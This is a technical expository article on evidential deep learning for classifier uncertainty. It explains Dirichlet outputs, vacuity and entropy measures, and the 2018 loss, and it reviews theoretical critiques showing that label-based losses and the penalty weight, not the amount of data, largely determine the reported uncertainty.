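# Theoretical and empirical critiques of evidential deep learning uncertainty

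## What an evidential network computes

Evidential deep learning (EDL) is a family of methods for training one neural network to output both a prediction and an estimate of how much evidence supports it. An ordinary image classifier turns a picture into a list of probabilities, say 70% truck and 30% car. An evidential classifier outputs a distribution over such lists, and its designers intend the spread of that distribution to show how far a user can rely on the 70%. EDL is attractive because it takes less computation than methods that run several networks, or one network many times, to get a comparable estimate. An evidential network needs only one forward pass, a single run from input to output.

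*Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) gave the approach its name. Since 2022, a series of papers has argued that the network's uncertainty figure does not measure ignorance. Those arguments depend on what the network outputs and what its training rewards.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose someone has tossed a coin a million times and seen heads on almost exactly half the tosses. The next toss is still uncertain. This uncertainty is called aleatoric because it comes from randomness in the outcome itself, and more data cannot remove it. Now suppose a second coin, possibly bent, has never been tossed. The sensible forecast for heads is again one half, but only because the forecaster has no reason to favor either side. A few hundred tosses would give the forecast much better support. Uncertainty that comes from the learner's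 lack of knowledge is epistemic, and more data should reduce it.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, use a similar pair of coins to show that a single probability cannot distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. If a coin's bias is unknown, averaging the chance of heads over every possible bias with equal weight gives 1/2, the same as for a coin that is certainly fair. The difference may be irrelevant to a forecaster who has to bet on the next toss, but they point out that it matters when the forecaster can decline to answer or collect more data. More training pictures will help a classifier with an unfamiliar vehicle, but not with a photograph so blurred that trucks and cars look alike.

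Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the set-up, though. In one of Hüllermeier and Waegeman's examples, two classes overlap on a single measurement, but adding a second measurement separates them, so the uncertainty is irreducible only for a learner limited to the first.

### From outputs to evidence

Researchers represent both kinds of uncertainty at once by using two levels of distribution. A first-order distribution gives a probability for each possible outcome. A second-order distribution is a distribution over first-order distributions, and its spread represents epistemic uncertainty. For a coin, the first-order distribution is determined by one number, the chance of heads, and the second-order distribution is a curve over the possible values of that number. The curves for the million-toss coin and the untossed coin both have a mean of 0.5, but the first is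 a spike with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 and the second is flat from 0 to 1.

With more than two classes the usual choice of second-order distribution is the Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter α for each class. The density it gives to a list of class probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on is proportional to

p₁^(α₁−1) × p₂^(α₂−1) × …

with one factor per class. Write S for the sum of the parameters. The average probability of class k is then αₖ/S, and for given averages a larger S makes the distribution narrower. When every parameter equals 1 the Dirichlet is flat, so that all lists of probabilities are equally likely.

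When labels are observed, Bayes' rule updates a Dirichlet by adding to each parameter the number of times its class occurred. Starting from the flat Dirichlet, the untossed coin has parameters (1, 1), and the million-toss coin has roughly (500,001, 500,001). Each parameter can therefore be read as a count of observations plus a prior value of 1.

EDL applies this scheme to the output of a network. An ordinary classifier ends in a softmax, which converts raw scores into probabilities that sum to one. Sensoy and colleagues replace it with a function whose output is never negative, such as the ReLU, which keeps positive scores and sets negative ones to zero. The output for each class is the evidence for that class, and adding 1 gives its Dirichlet parameter.

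A network that classifies trucks, cars and buses might produce raw outputs of 8, 1 and −2. These become evidence (8, 1, 0) and parameters (9, 2, 1), which sum to 12. The probabilities are 9/12, 2/12 and 1/12, or 0.75, 0.17 and 0.08. The measure of uncertainty is the vacuity, the number of classes divided by the sum of the parameters, here 3/12 = 0.25. Sensoy and colleagues take this measure from subjective logic, a formalism that divides one unit of belief among the possible answers and "I do not know". In this example, truck gets 8/12, car gets 1/12, bus gets nothing, and "I do not know" gets 3/12. If the network outputs no evidence for any class, the parameters are (1, 1, 1), each class gets a probability of one third, and the vacuity is 1.

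Multiplying all the parameters by ten would leave the probabilities unchanged but cut the vacuity from 0.25 to 0.025. An evidential network thus has a degree of freedom that an ordinary classifier's probabilities lack, and the dispute is over what determines its value.

In the coin case, the value comes from counting observations, but a classifier has nothing comparable to count. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) note that a coin supplies many observations of one unknown probability, whereas a learner can generally expect at most one label for any particular input. The 8 for truck is the output of a trained function, expressed in units of imaginary observations, and whether it behaves like a count depends on the training.

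### Other ways to read the same Dirichlet

Vacuity is one of several summaries in use. The survey *Prior and Posterior Networks* (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2021) gives formulas for two more, both using entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its mass.

The first is mutual information. Take the entropy of the average class probabilities, which counts uncertainty of both kinds, and subtract the average entropy of the individual probability lists in the Dirichlet, which counts only the aleatoric part. What remains is the amount that the true label would reveal about the class probabilities:

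Mutual information = −Σ (αₖ/S) × [ln(αₖ/S) − ψ(αₖ+1) + ψ(S+1)]

Here ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. In the truck example, the subtraction gives 0.72 − 0.65 = 0.07 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

The second is the entropy of the Dirichlet itself, or differential entropy:

Entropy = ln B(α) + (S − K) × ψ(S) − Σ (αₖ − 1) × ψ(αₖ)

where K is the number of classes and B(α) is the constant that scales the density to a total of one. It is highest for the flat Dirichlet and falls as the distribution narrows. It can be negative, because it describes a density over a continuous range.

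These formulas give the following values for four Dirichlets over three classes.

| Parameters | Mean probabilities | Entropy of the mean | Vacuity | Mutual information | Entropy of the Dirichlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 | 1 | 0.27 | −0.69 |
| (9, 2, 1) | 0.75, 0.17, 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.07 | −2.46 |
| (4, 4, 4) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.25 | 0.08 | −1.45 |
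| (100, 100, 100) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.01 | 0.003 | −4.52 |

Three of the rows make the same prediction, so the entropy of the mean is the same for all three, but each of the other measures distinguishes them. The row (100, 100, 100) is the three-class version of the million-toss coin, with a great deal of evidence that the outcomes are equally likely. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the term dissonance for uncertainty that comes from conflicting rather than missing evidence. Vacuity depends only on the total, so (9, 2, 1) and (4, 4, 4) both have a vacuity of 0.25, but the entropy of the Dirichlet is clearly higher for the second.

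### The 2018 loss

A network acquires its outputs by adjusting its weights to lower a loss, a number that scores its output on each training example. For one example, the loss of Sensoy and colleagues is

Loss = Σ [(yₖ − p̂ₖ)² + p̂ₖ(1 − p̂ₖ)/(S + 1)] + λ × KL(Dir(α̃) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1))

The sum runs over the classes, yₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest, and p̂ₖ is the mean probability αₖ/S.

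The sum is the data term, which equals the average squared error of a probability list drawn at random from the Dirichlet and scored against the label. Bengs and colleagues therefore describe it as an averaged Brier score, the standard squared-error measure for probability forecasts. Its first part decreases as the right class gets more probability. Its second part is the variance of the Dirichlet, which decreases as the distribution narrows. If the picture in the example really shows a truck, the parameters (9, 2, 1) give an error of 0.097 and a variance of 0.031. Multiplying the parameters by ten would leave the error unchanged but reduce the variance to 0.003.

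Sensoy and colleagues chose this squared-error data term over two logarithmic ones because those two gave "excessively high belief masses" and less stable results in their experiments.

The second half of the loss, the regulariser, penalises a Dirichlet for departing from the flat one. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution lies from another and is zero when they coincide. Before computing it, Sensoy and colleagues reset the true class's parameter to 1, which gives α̃, so evidence for the right class is not penalised. For a picture of a truck, the penalty applies to (1, 2, 1) and comes to 0.27, all of it due to the single unit of evidence for car. If the picture shows a car, the penalty applies to (9, 1, 1) and comes to 2.12. Removing misleading evidence therefore lowers the penalty. Sensoy and colleagues' stated aim is for total evidence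 to shrink to zero when the network cannot classify an example correctly.

*Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) writes the 2018 loss without removing the true class's evidence from the penalty. In this version, the penalty on the correct truck prediction is 1.77 instead of 0.27, and the pull towards the flat Dirichlet acts on every example, including those the network gets right. Because the two losses differ, a theorem about one may not hold for the other.

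The penalty weight λ sets the strength of the regulariser relative to the data term, and critics hold that it largely determines how much uncertainty the trained network outputs. In the 2018 paper, λ is the current epoch number (an epoch is one pass through the training data) divided by ten and capped at 1, so it rises over the first ten epochs and then stays constant. Sensoy and colleagues increased it gradually to keep the network from settling too early on flat outputs for examples it might later learn to classify.

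### Close relatives

Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, train a network to output a sharp Dirichlet on familiar data and a flat one on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are inputs unlike the training data. This method requires OOD examples during training. Posterior networks estimate the density of each class's training examples around an input and derive the evidence from it, so the evidence should decrease as inputs get further from the training data. Deep evidential regression extends the idea to numerical predictions, using a second-order distribution over the mean and variance of a normal distribution.

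A finding that an evidential network's uncertainty works or fails means little unless we know which measure of uncertainty the experimenters used. Malinin and Gales trained a prior network on handwritten digits with heavy noise added and tested how well it could detect characters from other alphabets. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random OOD input above a random familiar one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.998 when they measured uncertainty by the entropy of the Dirichlet, but 0.223, far worse than guessing, when they used mutual information computed from the same outputs.

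The term for the spread of the Dirichlet varies between papers. Malinin and Gales call it "distributional" uncertainty and reserve "epistemic" for uncertainty about the network's weights. Shen and colleagues treat distributional uncertainty as a kind of epistemic uncertainty, and Bengs and colleagues call the spread epistemic.

### Ensembles and dropout

An ordinary classifier produces one list of probabilities for each input, so it gives no spread over possible lists. The older way to get that spread is to collect several lists.

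In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) build a deep ensemble by training several networks separately, five by default, and averaging their predictions. Each network is trained on the whole training set, and only the random starting weights and the order of the examples differ. They found these differences sufficient in practice, and giving each network its own random resample of the data made results worse.

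Researchers treat disagreement among the networks in an ensemble as epistemic uncertainty and measure it with mutual information, as they do for a Dirichlet. If two networks both assign truck and car a probability of 0.5, their mutual information is zero, and the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. If one assigns truck 0.95 and the other assigns it 0.05, the average is still 0.5, but the mutual information is about 0.49 nats. An ensemble of five networks requires five rounds of training, five sets of weights in memory and five forward passes for every input.

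Monte Carlo dropout gets its spread of predictions from one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off some of the network's units at random on each pass, and engineers normally disable it after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, leave it on. They run the same input through the network repeatedly, with different units missing each time, then average the outputs and measure how much they vary. This takes one round of training and one set of weights, but many passes for each prediction. Gal and Ghahramani point out that the passes can run in parallel, so that together they take no longer than one. The total computation still grows with the number of passes.

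### The promise

Malinin and Gales state the aim most directly, which is to train one network to output the distribution that a Bayesian ensemble only samples. Ulmer and colleagues illustrate the hoped-for result on a small dataset of petal measurements from three species of iris, comparing an ensemble of 50 networks, 50 dropout passes and one evidential network. At a point far from the training data, the ensemble and the dropout passes still gave higher probability to two of the species, while the evidential network gave an almost flat Dirichlet. The comparison is only an illustration, since it used three test points on a toy dataset.

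Sensoy and colleagues ran larger experiments. Their network matched an ordinary one on handwritten digits (99.3% accuracy against 99.4%), and on five classes of small photographs it reached 83%, against 76% for the ordinary network, 79% for an ensemble and 84% for dropout. When they showed the digit network letters instead of digits, its predictions were much closer to an even spread over the ten classes than those of any other method. But they measured this by the entropy of each method's mean probabilities, because the other methods don't produce a vacuity value. They used vacuity only in a separate check, where accuracy rose as they discarded predictions with high vacuity. The comparison with other methods is therefore evidence about the network's first-order probabilities, and did not test whether vacuity tracks ignorance better than another method's measure of disagreement.

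According to Shen and colleagues, the literature claims that EDL avoids the extra computation of sampling, detects OOD inputs better than the alternatives, and separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, all in a single pass. This separation requires the Dirichlet to be wide where the network lacks knowledge and narrow elsewhere. Ulmer and colleagues, whose survey is broadly sympathetic, caution that this picture is idealised and that the usual way of training neural networks does not encourage a Dirichlet network to behave this way.

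## Why a loss computed from labels does not reward admitting ignorance

Bengs and colleagues explain why ordinary training does little to make a Dirichlet network report ignorance. Class labels provide information about class probabilities but not about how well a learner knows them. A loss computed from labels therefore cannot test whether a second-order distribution's spread reflects the learner's ignorance, and the losses in use favour a spread that has little to do with it.

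### What labels can teach

A label is a random draw from the class probabilities. If 70% of the vehicles that look a certain way are trucks, about seven in ten of their labels will be "truck", and a learner with enough labels can recover the 70%. The loss has to have the right form for this to work, though. Suppose a forecaster believes that a coin lands heads with probability 0.7 and has to announce some number q. Under the Brier score her expected loss is

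0.42 + 2(q − 0.7)²

and she does best by announcing 0.7. Now suppose the loss is the chance that a guess drawn at random from her forecast turns out wrong. Her expected loss is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, which equals 0.7 − 0.4q, so she does best by announcing that heads is certain. She believes no such thing.

A scoring rule is proper if its expected loss is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probabilities, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier score and the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the observed label, are both strictly proper. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) traces the idea of proper scoring to Leonard Savage's 1971 work on eliciting beliefs, which Gneiting and Raftery developed further in 2007. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) explains that under a strictly proper rule,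 a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting what she believes.

Training data rarely contain two labels for the same input, so a classifier also needs the assumption that similar inputs have similar class probabilities. Bengs and colleagues point out that decision trees make this assumption explicitly. A tree assigns the same class probabilities to all inputs in a region. With that assumption, labels and a proper scoring rule are enough to learn first-order probabilities.

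No comparable data exist for the second-order distribution. To estimate a Dirichlet in the same way, a learner would need several lists of class probabilities for the same picture, such as 70/30, 62/38 and 75/25. Nobody observes such lists, and even if someone could, they would all be identical because the picture has one fixed list of class probabilities. Bengs and colleagues conclude that these data "cannot exist even in principle". The Dirichlet is supposed to describe the learner's state of knowledge, which depends partly on the learner's assumptions. For example, giving the learner a more flexible model raises its epistemic uncertainty even when the data stay the same.

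A second-order loss cannot simply steer the learner towards a true answer. Bengs and colleagues want it to produce predictions that are both correct, with much of their mass near the true class probabilities, and faithful, with a spread that reflects how much the learner knows. Faithfulness is harder to achieve because class labels are the only feedback. They also warn that a loss can impose uncertainty on a learner by rewarding a wide distribution whether or not the learner is ignorant.

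### Why averaging favours certainty

The data term in evidential deep learning is a first-order loss averaged over the model's predicted distribution over class probabilities. The 2018 version uses the Brier score, and posterior networks use the log loss. This average is the expected loss of a forecaster who draws her forecast at random from her distribution over possible forecasts. Bengs and colleagues ask why anyone would forecast this way, since using the mean of that distribution would give a lower expected loss.

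A loss computed from labels does not reward admitting ignorance, because of Jensen's inequality. If a loss is convex, meaning that its curve bends upwards, the loss at an average is never greater than the average of the losses. For example, a second-order distribution that puts half its mass on a 0.5 chance of heads and half on 0.9 has a mean of 0.7. If the coin lands heads, the log loss at 0.7 is 0.36, while the losses at 0.5 and 0.9 average 0.40. If it lands tails, the figures are 1.20 and 1.50. The Dirac distribution at 0.7, which expresses no uncertainty about the chance of heads, therefore has the lower loss for both outcomes.

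Now toss a coin ten times and get seven heads. For a second-order distribution with mean m and variance v, the averaged Brier score over the ten tosses is

0.42 + 2(m − 0.7)² + 2v

so all variance adds to the loss. A Bayesian who began with the flat Dirichlet would hold parameters (8, 4), with a standard deviation of 0.13. This is a reasonable state of mind after ten tosses, given that a fair coin produces seven or more heads 17% of the time. It scores 0.456. The Dirac distribution at 0.7 scores 0.42 and wins.

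With 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, the Bayesian's standard deviation shrinks to 0.005 and her score improves to 0.42004. The Dirac distribution at 0.7 still scores better, at 0.42. So whether there are ten tosses or ten thousand, the loss is minimized by expressing certainty that the chance of heads is 0.7.

The improper loss in the forecasting example has the same flaw. Because it averages over random guesses, a forecaster does best by always guessing a single outcome. Averaging over randomly announced probabilities likewise favors always announcing the same probability. In the 2018 loss, the variance term creates this preference for a single probability.

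No Dirichlet distribution is a Dirac distribution, so the loss has no minimum within the Dirichlet family. Parameters of (7, 3), (70, 30) and (700, 300) give losses of 0.458, 0.424 and 0.4204, and larger parameters in the same ratio lower the loss slightly further. Where a real network stops along this path depends on its architecture, length of training and regulariser. The argument therefore describes what the loss rewards and does not predict the output of any particular trained network. Bengs and colleagues grant that most published work reports good results with these methods, but add that the reasons are not always clear.

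### Two requirements and three theorems

For their formal results, Bengs and colleagues return to the coin. They call a second-order loss "appropriate" if the distribution that minimises it on the observed tosses meets two requirements:

- **Falling uncertainty.** On average, the distribution's uncertainty never rises when the sample grows by one toss, and it falls at some point.
- **Vanishing uncertainty.** As the number of tosses goes to infinity, the distribution converges to the Dirac distribution at the true chance of heads.

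These are modest demands, and a Bayesian's Dirichlet satisfies both.

Theorem 1 states that averaging a convex loss such as the Brier score or the log loss is not appropriate. The proof generalises the coin case. For any second-order distribution, the Dirac distribution at its mean does at least as well, so the best Dirac distribution is a minimiser at every sample size. The loss therefore does not reward expressing uncertainty while data are limited, and uncertainty that starts at zero cannot fall as the sample grows. The second requirement does hold, because the observed share of heads converges to the true probability.

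Bayes' rule combines the data with a prior, but the averaged loss supplies only the data. A regulariser can add the missing prior. Bengs and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Bissiri, Holmes and Walker showing that a Bayesian posterior minimises the averaged log loss plus the KL divergence from the prior, so a penalty for departing from the flat Dirichlet has a Bayesian interpretation. But evidential training adds that penalty at every example, whereas a Bayesian uses the prior once. Bengs and colleagues note that, as a result, the prior's influence does not fade as data accumulate.

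Bengs and colleagues also note that the incentive to narrow the distribution depends on the coin's bias. Under the Brier score, a flat distribution has an expected loss of 0.67 for any coin. If the coin always lands heads, moving to the Dirac distribution at 1 reduces the loss to zero. If the coin is fair, moving to the Dirac distribution at 0.5 reduces it by only 0.17, and a moderate penalty on narrow distributions can outweigh that. Even when a learner has correctly identified the coin as fair, a nearly flat distribution may therefore minimize its penalized loss. Bengs and colleagues interpret such a distribution as expressing knowledge that the prediction hardly matters.

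Theorems 2 and 3 deal with the regularised loss. According to Theorem 2, if the penalty weight λ is too large, uncertainty does not vanish in the limit. According to Theorem 3, if λ is too small, the minimiser is a Dirac distribution at every sample size, just as it is with no penalty. Bengs and colleagues acknowledged that some values of λ might lie between the two ranges, where neither theorem applies.

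Shen and colleagues found an error in both proofs. With a flat prior, the penalty is −λ times the distribution's entropy, up to a constant. Each proof compares a spread-out distribution with a Dirac distribution and takes the latter's entropy to be 0. That would be right if the chance of heads could take only finitely many values. On a continuous range, the relevant quantity is differential entropy. For a uniform distribution over an interval of width w, this is ln w, which is −6.9 at a width of one thousandth, −13.8 at one millionth, and falls without limit as the width shrinks. A Dirac distribution has an entropy of minus infinity, so its penalty is infinite for any positive λ.

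This correction invalidates Theorem 3. Its proof argues that for small λ, collapsing a distribution to a point reduces the loss by enough to outweigh the drop in entropy. With the correct entropy, it never does. The correction also strengthens Theorem 2, because a slightly spread-out distribution now beats the Dirac distribution for every positive λ, not only for large ones. Shen and colleagues prove this stronger result without the smoothness condition that Theorem 2 needed. As the sample grows, the minimiser converges to a distribution whose width is determined by λ.

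The corrected argument against these losses is simpler than the original. The learner is certain from the start if λ is zero and never becomes certain if λ is positive.

The requirement that uncertainty fall with more data can also fail for positive λ, although neither paper works out an example. For the log loss with λ = 1, the minimiser is the flat Dirichlet with the observed share of each outcome added to its parameters. After one coin toss it is (2, 1) or (1, 2), with a differential entropy of −0.19. As the number of tosses of a fair coin grows without limit, it approaches (1.5, 1.5), with an entropy of −0.05. This is closer to the flat Dirichlet's value of 0, so the learner ends up less certain than it was after one toss.

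The argument so far assumes a penalty on the whole Dirichlet. The loss that Sensoy and colleagues published in 2018 exempts evidence for the true class. For inputs whose label never varies, that evidence can grow without limit while the penalty stays at zero. As in Theorem 1, the loss is then lowest when the predicted uncertainty is zero, whatever the value of λ.

### The 2022 simulation

Bengs and colleagues also simulated tossing a fair coin and a coin with a 5% chance of heads, between 10 and 100,000 times, and computed the second-order distribution that minimised the regularised Brier loss. To keep the search manageable, they considered only mixtures of two Dirichlets. They divided the range from 0 to 1 into 1,000 bins and measured entropy in bits, so a distribution inside one bin has an entropy of 0 and a flat one has an entropy of 9.97. These are their averages over ten runs for the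 fair coin.

| λ | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.00001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.38 | 6.53 | 4.87 | 3.44 | 1.58 |
| 0.5 | 9.22 | 7.69 | 5.98 | 4.37 | 2.73 |
| 1 | 9.62 | 8.19 | 6.43 | 4.94 | 3.22 |
| 10 | 9.96 | 9.68 | 8.19 | 6.53 | 4.87 |

Bengs and colleagues consider these figures consistent with their theorems. With small λ the distribution is a point mass, and with large λ it is still far from a point mass after 100,000 tosses. They add that with few tosses, a modest change in λ moves the result from complete certainty to nearly complete ignorance.

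The table's entries depend almost entirely on the ratio N/λ, though this is an interpretation, as the paper does not discuss the pattern. A ratio of 1,000 gives 6.53, 6.43 and 6.53 in three rows, and a ratio of 10,000 gives 4.87, 4.94 and 4.87. Each tenfold increase in N lowers the entropy by about 1.66 bits, which corresponds to a distribution's width shrinking by a factor of the square root of ten, the rate at which statistical estimates normally sharpen. A bell curve with variance λ/(2N) reproduces all but one of the entries for λ of 0.1 or more and N of 100 or more, to within about a tenth of a bit.

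Bengs and colleagues state the loss with one penalty per example, which at λ = 0.1 would give about 9.7 bits at every sample size. The figures in the table instead fit a single penalty for the whole sample, as in ordinary Bayesian updating. The exception is the row for λ = 0.00001, where a single penalty predicts about 1.5 bits at N = 10 but the table has 0. The remaining zeros in that row do not support Theorem 3 either, because any distribution much narrower than a bin can score 0.

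If this reading is right, the simulation does not show how the stated loss behaves, and it makes that loss look better than it is. Bengs and colleagues conclude that uncertainty does not decrease as the sample grows. That fairly describes the stated loss, but their table shows a steady decrease. Even the 4.87 bits at λ = 10 and N = 100,000 correspond to a standard deviation of only 0.007, and more tosses would reduce it further. A single penalty for the whole sample seems to meet both of their requirements at any fixed positive λ. The problem would then be applying the penalty again for every example, and using a prior would be harmless in itself.

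Applying the penalty once for the whole dataset is equivalent to dividing the per-example λ by N. Bengs and colleagues consider a λ that decreases with N, but object that something outside the learner would then control its uncertainty. This objection is not very strong for a coin, since N is the number of tosses and a Bayesian uses it too. It is much stronger for a classifier, where the relevant number is how many training examples bear on a particular input, and nobody has that count. Dividing λ by the size of the whole training set would narrow the distribution for a vehicle that appears once in the data as much as for one that appears ten thousand times.

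The choice of λ also remains arbitrary under a single penalty. Raising it tenfold has the same effect as discarding nine tenths of the tosses. The two coins give nearly identical entropies, 4.87 and 4.85 bits at λ = 0.1 and N = 1,000, although the true chance of heads is easier to estimate for the heavily biased coin. A Bayesian's distribution would be about 1.2 bits narrower for that coin. Bengs and colleagues cite the similarity as evidence that λ merely limits overconfidence without regard to the data. But the similarity should be expected with squared error, because the loss has the same curvature everywhere between 0 and 1.

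### Whether any other loss would work

The 2022 theorems cover the losses that researchers had proposed, and Bengs and colleagues allowed that a different loss might work. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman asked whether any loss could do for second-order predictions what proper scoring rules do for first-order ones.

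They begin by extending the definition. Let Q be the second-order distribution that expresses what a learner believes, R the one it reports, and L(R, y) the loss when the label turns out to be y. The learner's expected loss is

S(R, Q) = average over p drawn from Q of [average over y drawn from p of L(R, y)]

The rule is proper if reporting R = Q always achieves the lowest value, and strictly proper if no other report does. Under a strictly proper rule, a learner with a flat belief would do best by reporting a flat distribution.

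Bengs and colleagues' main theorem shows that no loss in either of two broad groups is proper. The first group contains nearly continuous losses that are lower exactly when the report gives the observed label a higher mean probability. The second contains losses that treat errors on different labels about equally but are sometimes lower when the report gives the observed label a lower mean probability, which can happen when a loss pulls strongly towards the flat distribution. They present the two groups as generalisations of a λ that is too small and one that is too large. A parallel theorem covers numerical predictions.

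Both proofs rely on a belief whose holder gains by reporting something else. For losses with a strong pull towards flatness, the simplest case has two labels. The conditions guarantee that some other report has a lower loss whichever label appears, so nobody would report the original belief. For losses that follow the mean probability, Bengs and colleagues consider a learner that is almost sure of tails and argue that it would do better to claim complete certainty.

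That argument does not hold for every loss in the class. Suppose we score a second-order distribution by the Brier score of its mean, ignoring its spread. With two labels, this loss meets the theorem's conditions. A learner whose mean probability of heads is 0.1 has an expected loss of 0.18 if it reports its distribution honestly and 0.20 if it reports that tails is certain. Under this loss, no report ever has a lower expected loss than the honest one, so the loss is proper and the theorem is too strong as worded.

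The counterexample is no use to anyone who wants to measure ignorance, however. It gives every distribution with the same mean the same score, so honesty costs nothing but earns nothing either. Measuring ignorance takes a strictly proper rule, and a short argument that the paper does not give rules one out for every loss of this form. The two averages in the definition collapse into one:

S(R, Q) = Σ (mean probability of class k under Q) × L(R, k)

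A learner's expected loss depends on its belief Q only through Q's mean. Suppose one learner has seen no tosses of a coin and another has seen a million, half of them heads. Both give heads a mean probability of 0.5, so for any report R both expect a loss of ½L(R, heads) + ½L(R, tails), and the same reports are best for both. A strictly proper rule would have to make the flat distribution the only best report for the first learner and the spike the only best report for the second, which no loss computed from labels can do.

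This conclusion is firmer than that of Bengs and colleagues, who say that their results do not completely exclude a suitable loss. Their explanation of the difficulty supports the firmer conclusion, though. The prediction is a distribution over distributions and the observation is a single label, so the comparison skips the level in between, a distribution over labels. They add that learning at the second-order level seems to require a prior, which will influence how much uncertainty the learner reports. They also mention that Whitcomb and Benson noticed something similar in 1996 for one particular scoring rule.

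Later papers treat this obstacle as real. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) says that minimising a loss cannot account for epistemic uncertainty. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) excludes second-order predictions, partly because there is no broadly accepted way to evaluate them.

*Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a test with the same limitation. It calls a two-class predictor epistemically calibrated if, among all inputs that receive the same second-order distribution, the share of positive labels equals that distribution's mean. This is stricter than ordinary calibration because inputs with the same mean but different spreads have to pass separately. The test can therefore reveal when a model's probabilities are accurate only on average across narrow and wide distributions. But the paper also proves that once a predictor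 passes, its spread provides no information about the label beyond what the mean provides. It follows from the definition that a predictor can pass while reporting no epistemic uncertainty, by outputting a Dirac distribution at a well-calibrated probability for every input. Passing the test therefore does not show that a predictor's spread is right.

### How far the objection of Shen and colleagues reaches

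Shen and colleagues consider the 2023 result "of rather limited applicability" because it covers losses that average over labels drawn from a target distribution. Evidential methods, they say, instead minimise a KL divergence between the network's Dirichlet and a target Dirichlet. Ordinary evidential training uses the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the network's distribution. Distillation, which trains a network to reproduce the outputs of an ensemble or another model, uses the forward KL divergence, which averages over the target's. If a sensible target is available, they argue, matching it by KL divergence can teach a network a faithful second-order distribution.

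Shen and colleagues' objection fails for ordinary evidential training, and their own theorem shows why. They prove that minimising the reverse divergence to a fixed target is equivalent to minimising an average over training examples, where each term depends only on the network's prediction and one label. The 2023 paper analyses losses of this form. The target depends on the class probabilities and λ, not on how much data the learner has seen. Shen and colleagues partly concede this when they remark that the target in the standard methods may not be meaningful. The extra term that prior networks use for out-of-distribution examples is different because an engineer sets its flat target by hand.

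The theorem does not apply to distillation. An ensemble of five networks provides five probability lists for a given picture, and the student's loss compares its Dirichlet with those lists instead of with a label. The log loss is strictly proper when it scores a distribution over such lists against observed lists. Bengs and colleagues had said that a meaningful second-order loss would need observations of this kind, and they distinguish their setting from that of a 1971 paper by Murphy and von Holstein, in which the loss takes a first-order distribution as its observation. The theorem also does not cover losses computed from several labels per input.

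However, an ensemble's lists are the outputs of trained networks, not draws of the true class probabilities. Bengs and colleagues rightly say that no such draws exist. A distilled network therefore learns how much its teachers disagree. If all five teachers make the same confident error about an unfamiliar vehicle, the loss rewards the student for being just as confident.

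## How the penalty weight sets the reported uncertainty

Ordinary evidential training pulls a network's Dirichlet distribution towards a fixed target. Shen and colleagues give an exact formula for this target under the log loss with a flat prior. In the formula, the penalty weight λ alone determines how much evidence the network should report.

### Deriving the target

Take an input whose true class probabilities are t₁, t₂ and so on, and let Q be the distribution over probability lists p that the network outputs for it. Averaged over the labels such an input can receive, the loss is

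Loss = E[−Σ tₖ ln pₖ] + λ × KL(Q ‖ flat)

where E is the average over lists drawn from Q. The flat density is the same everywhere, so the KL divergence equals E[ln Q(p)] plus a constant. Taking λ outside gives

Loss = λ × E[ln Q(p) − Σ (tₖ/λ) ln pₖ] + constant

The sum in the brackets is the logarithm of p₁^(t₁/λ) × p₂^(t₂/λ) × …, which is the density of a Dirichlet with parameters 1 + tₖ/λ, up to scale. The average is therefore the KL divergence from Q to that Dirichlet, again up to a constant, and it is lowest when the two coincide. The ideal network outputs

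αₖ = 1 + tₖ/λ

This is Theorem 5.1 of Shen and colleagues, applied to class labels in their Example 5.2. It does not include the number of training examples, because the loss adds the penalty for every example.

The evidence for class k is tₖ/λ, where tₖ is the true probability of the class and λ is the penalty weight, so the total evidence is 1/λ for every input. The ideal evidential network therefore holds no more information than an ordinary classifier that has learned the same probabilities, because anyone who knows λ can compute the whole Dirichlet from that classifier's output.

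### The ten-class case

With K classes, the Dirichlet parameters sum to K + 1/λ, and the vacuity is K/(K + 1/λ). The table gives the ideal output for ten classes when the input's class is certain, so the true aleatoric uncertainty is zero. The aleatoric estimate is the average entropy of the class probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet, and its maximum for ten classes is 2.30 nats.

| λ | Sum of parameters | Vacuity | Mutual information | Reported probability of the certain class | Aleatoric estimate |
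|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10,010 | 0.001 | 0.0004 | 0.999 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 110 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 1.49 |
| 1 | 11 | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 1.93 |

These values hold for any amount of data. The values in the vacuity column also hold for any input from the training distribution, whether clear or blurred, common or rare. A type of vehicle shown in one picture in a million gets the same vacuity as one shown in half of them.

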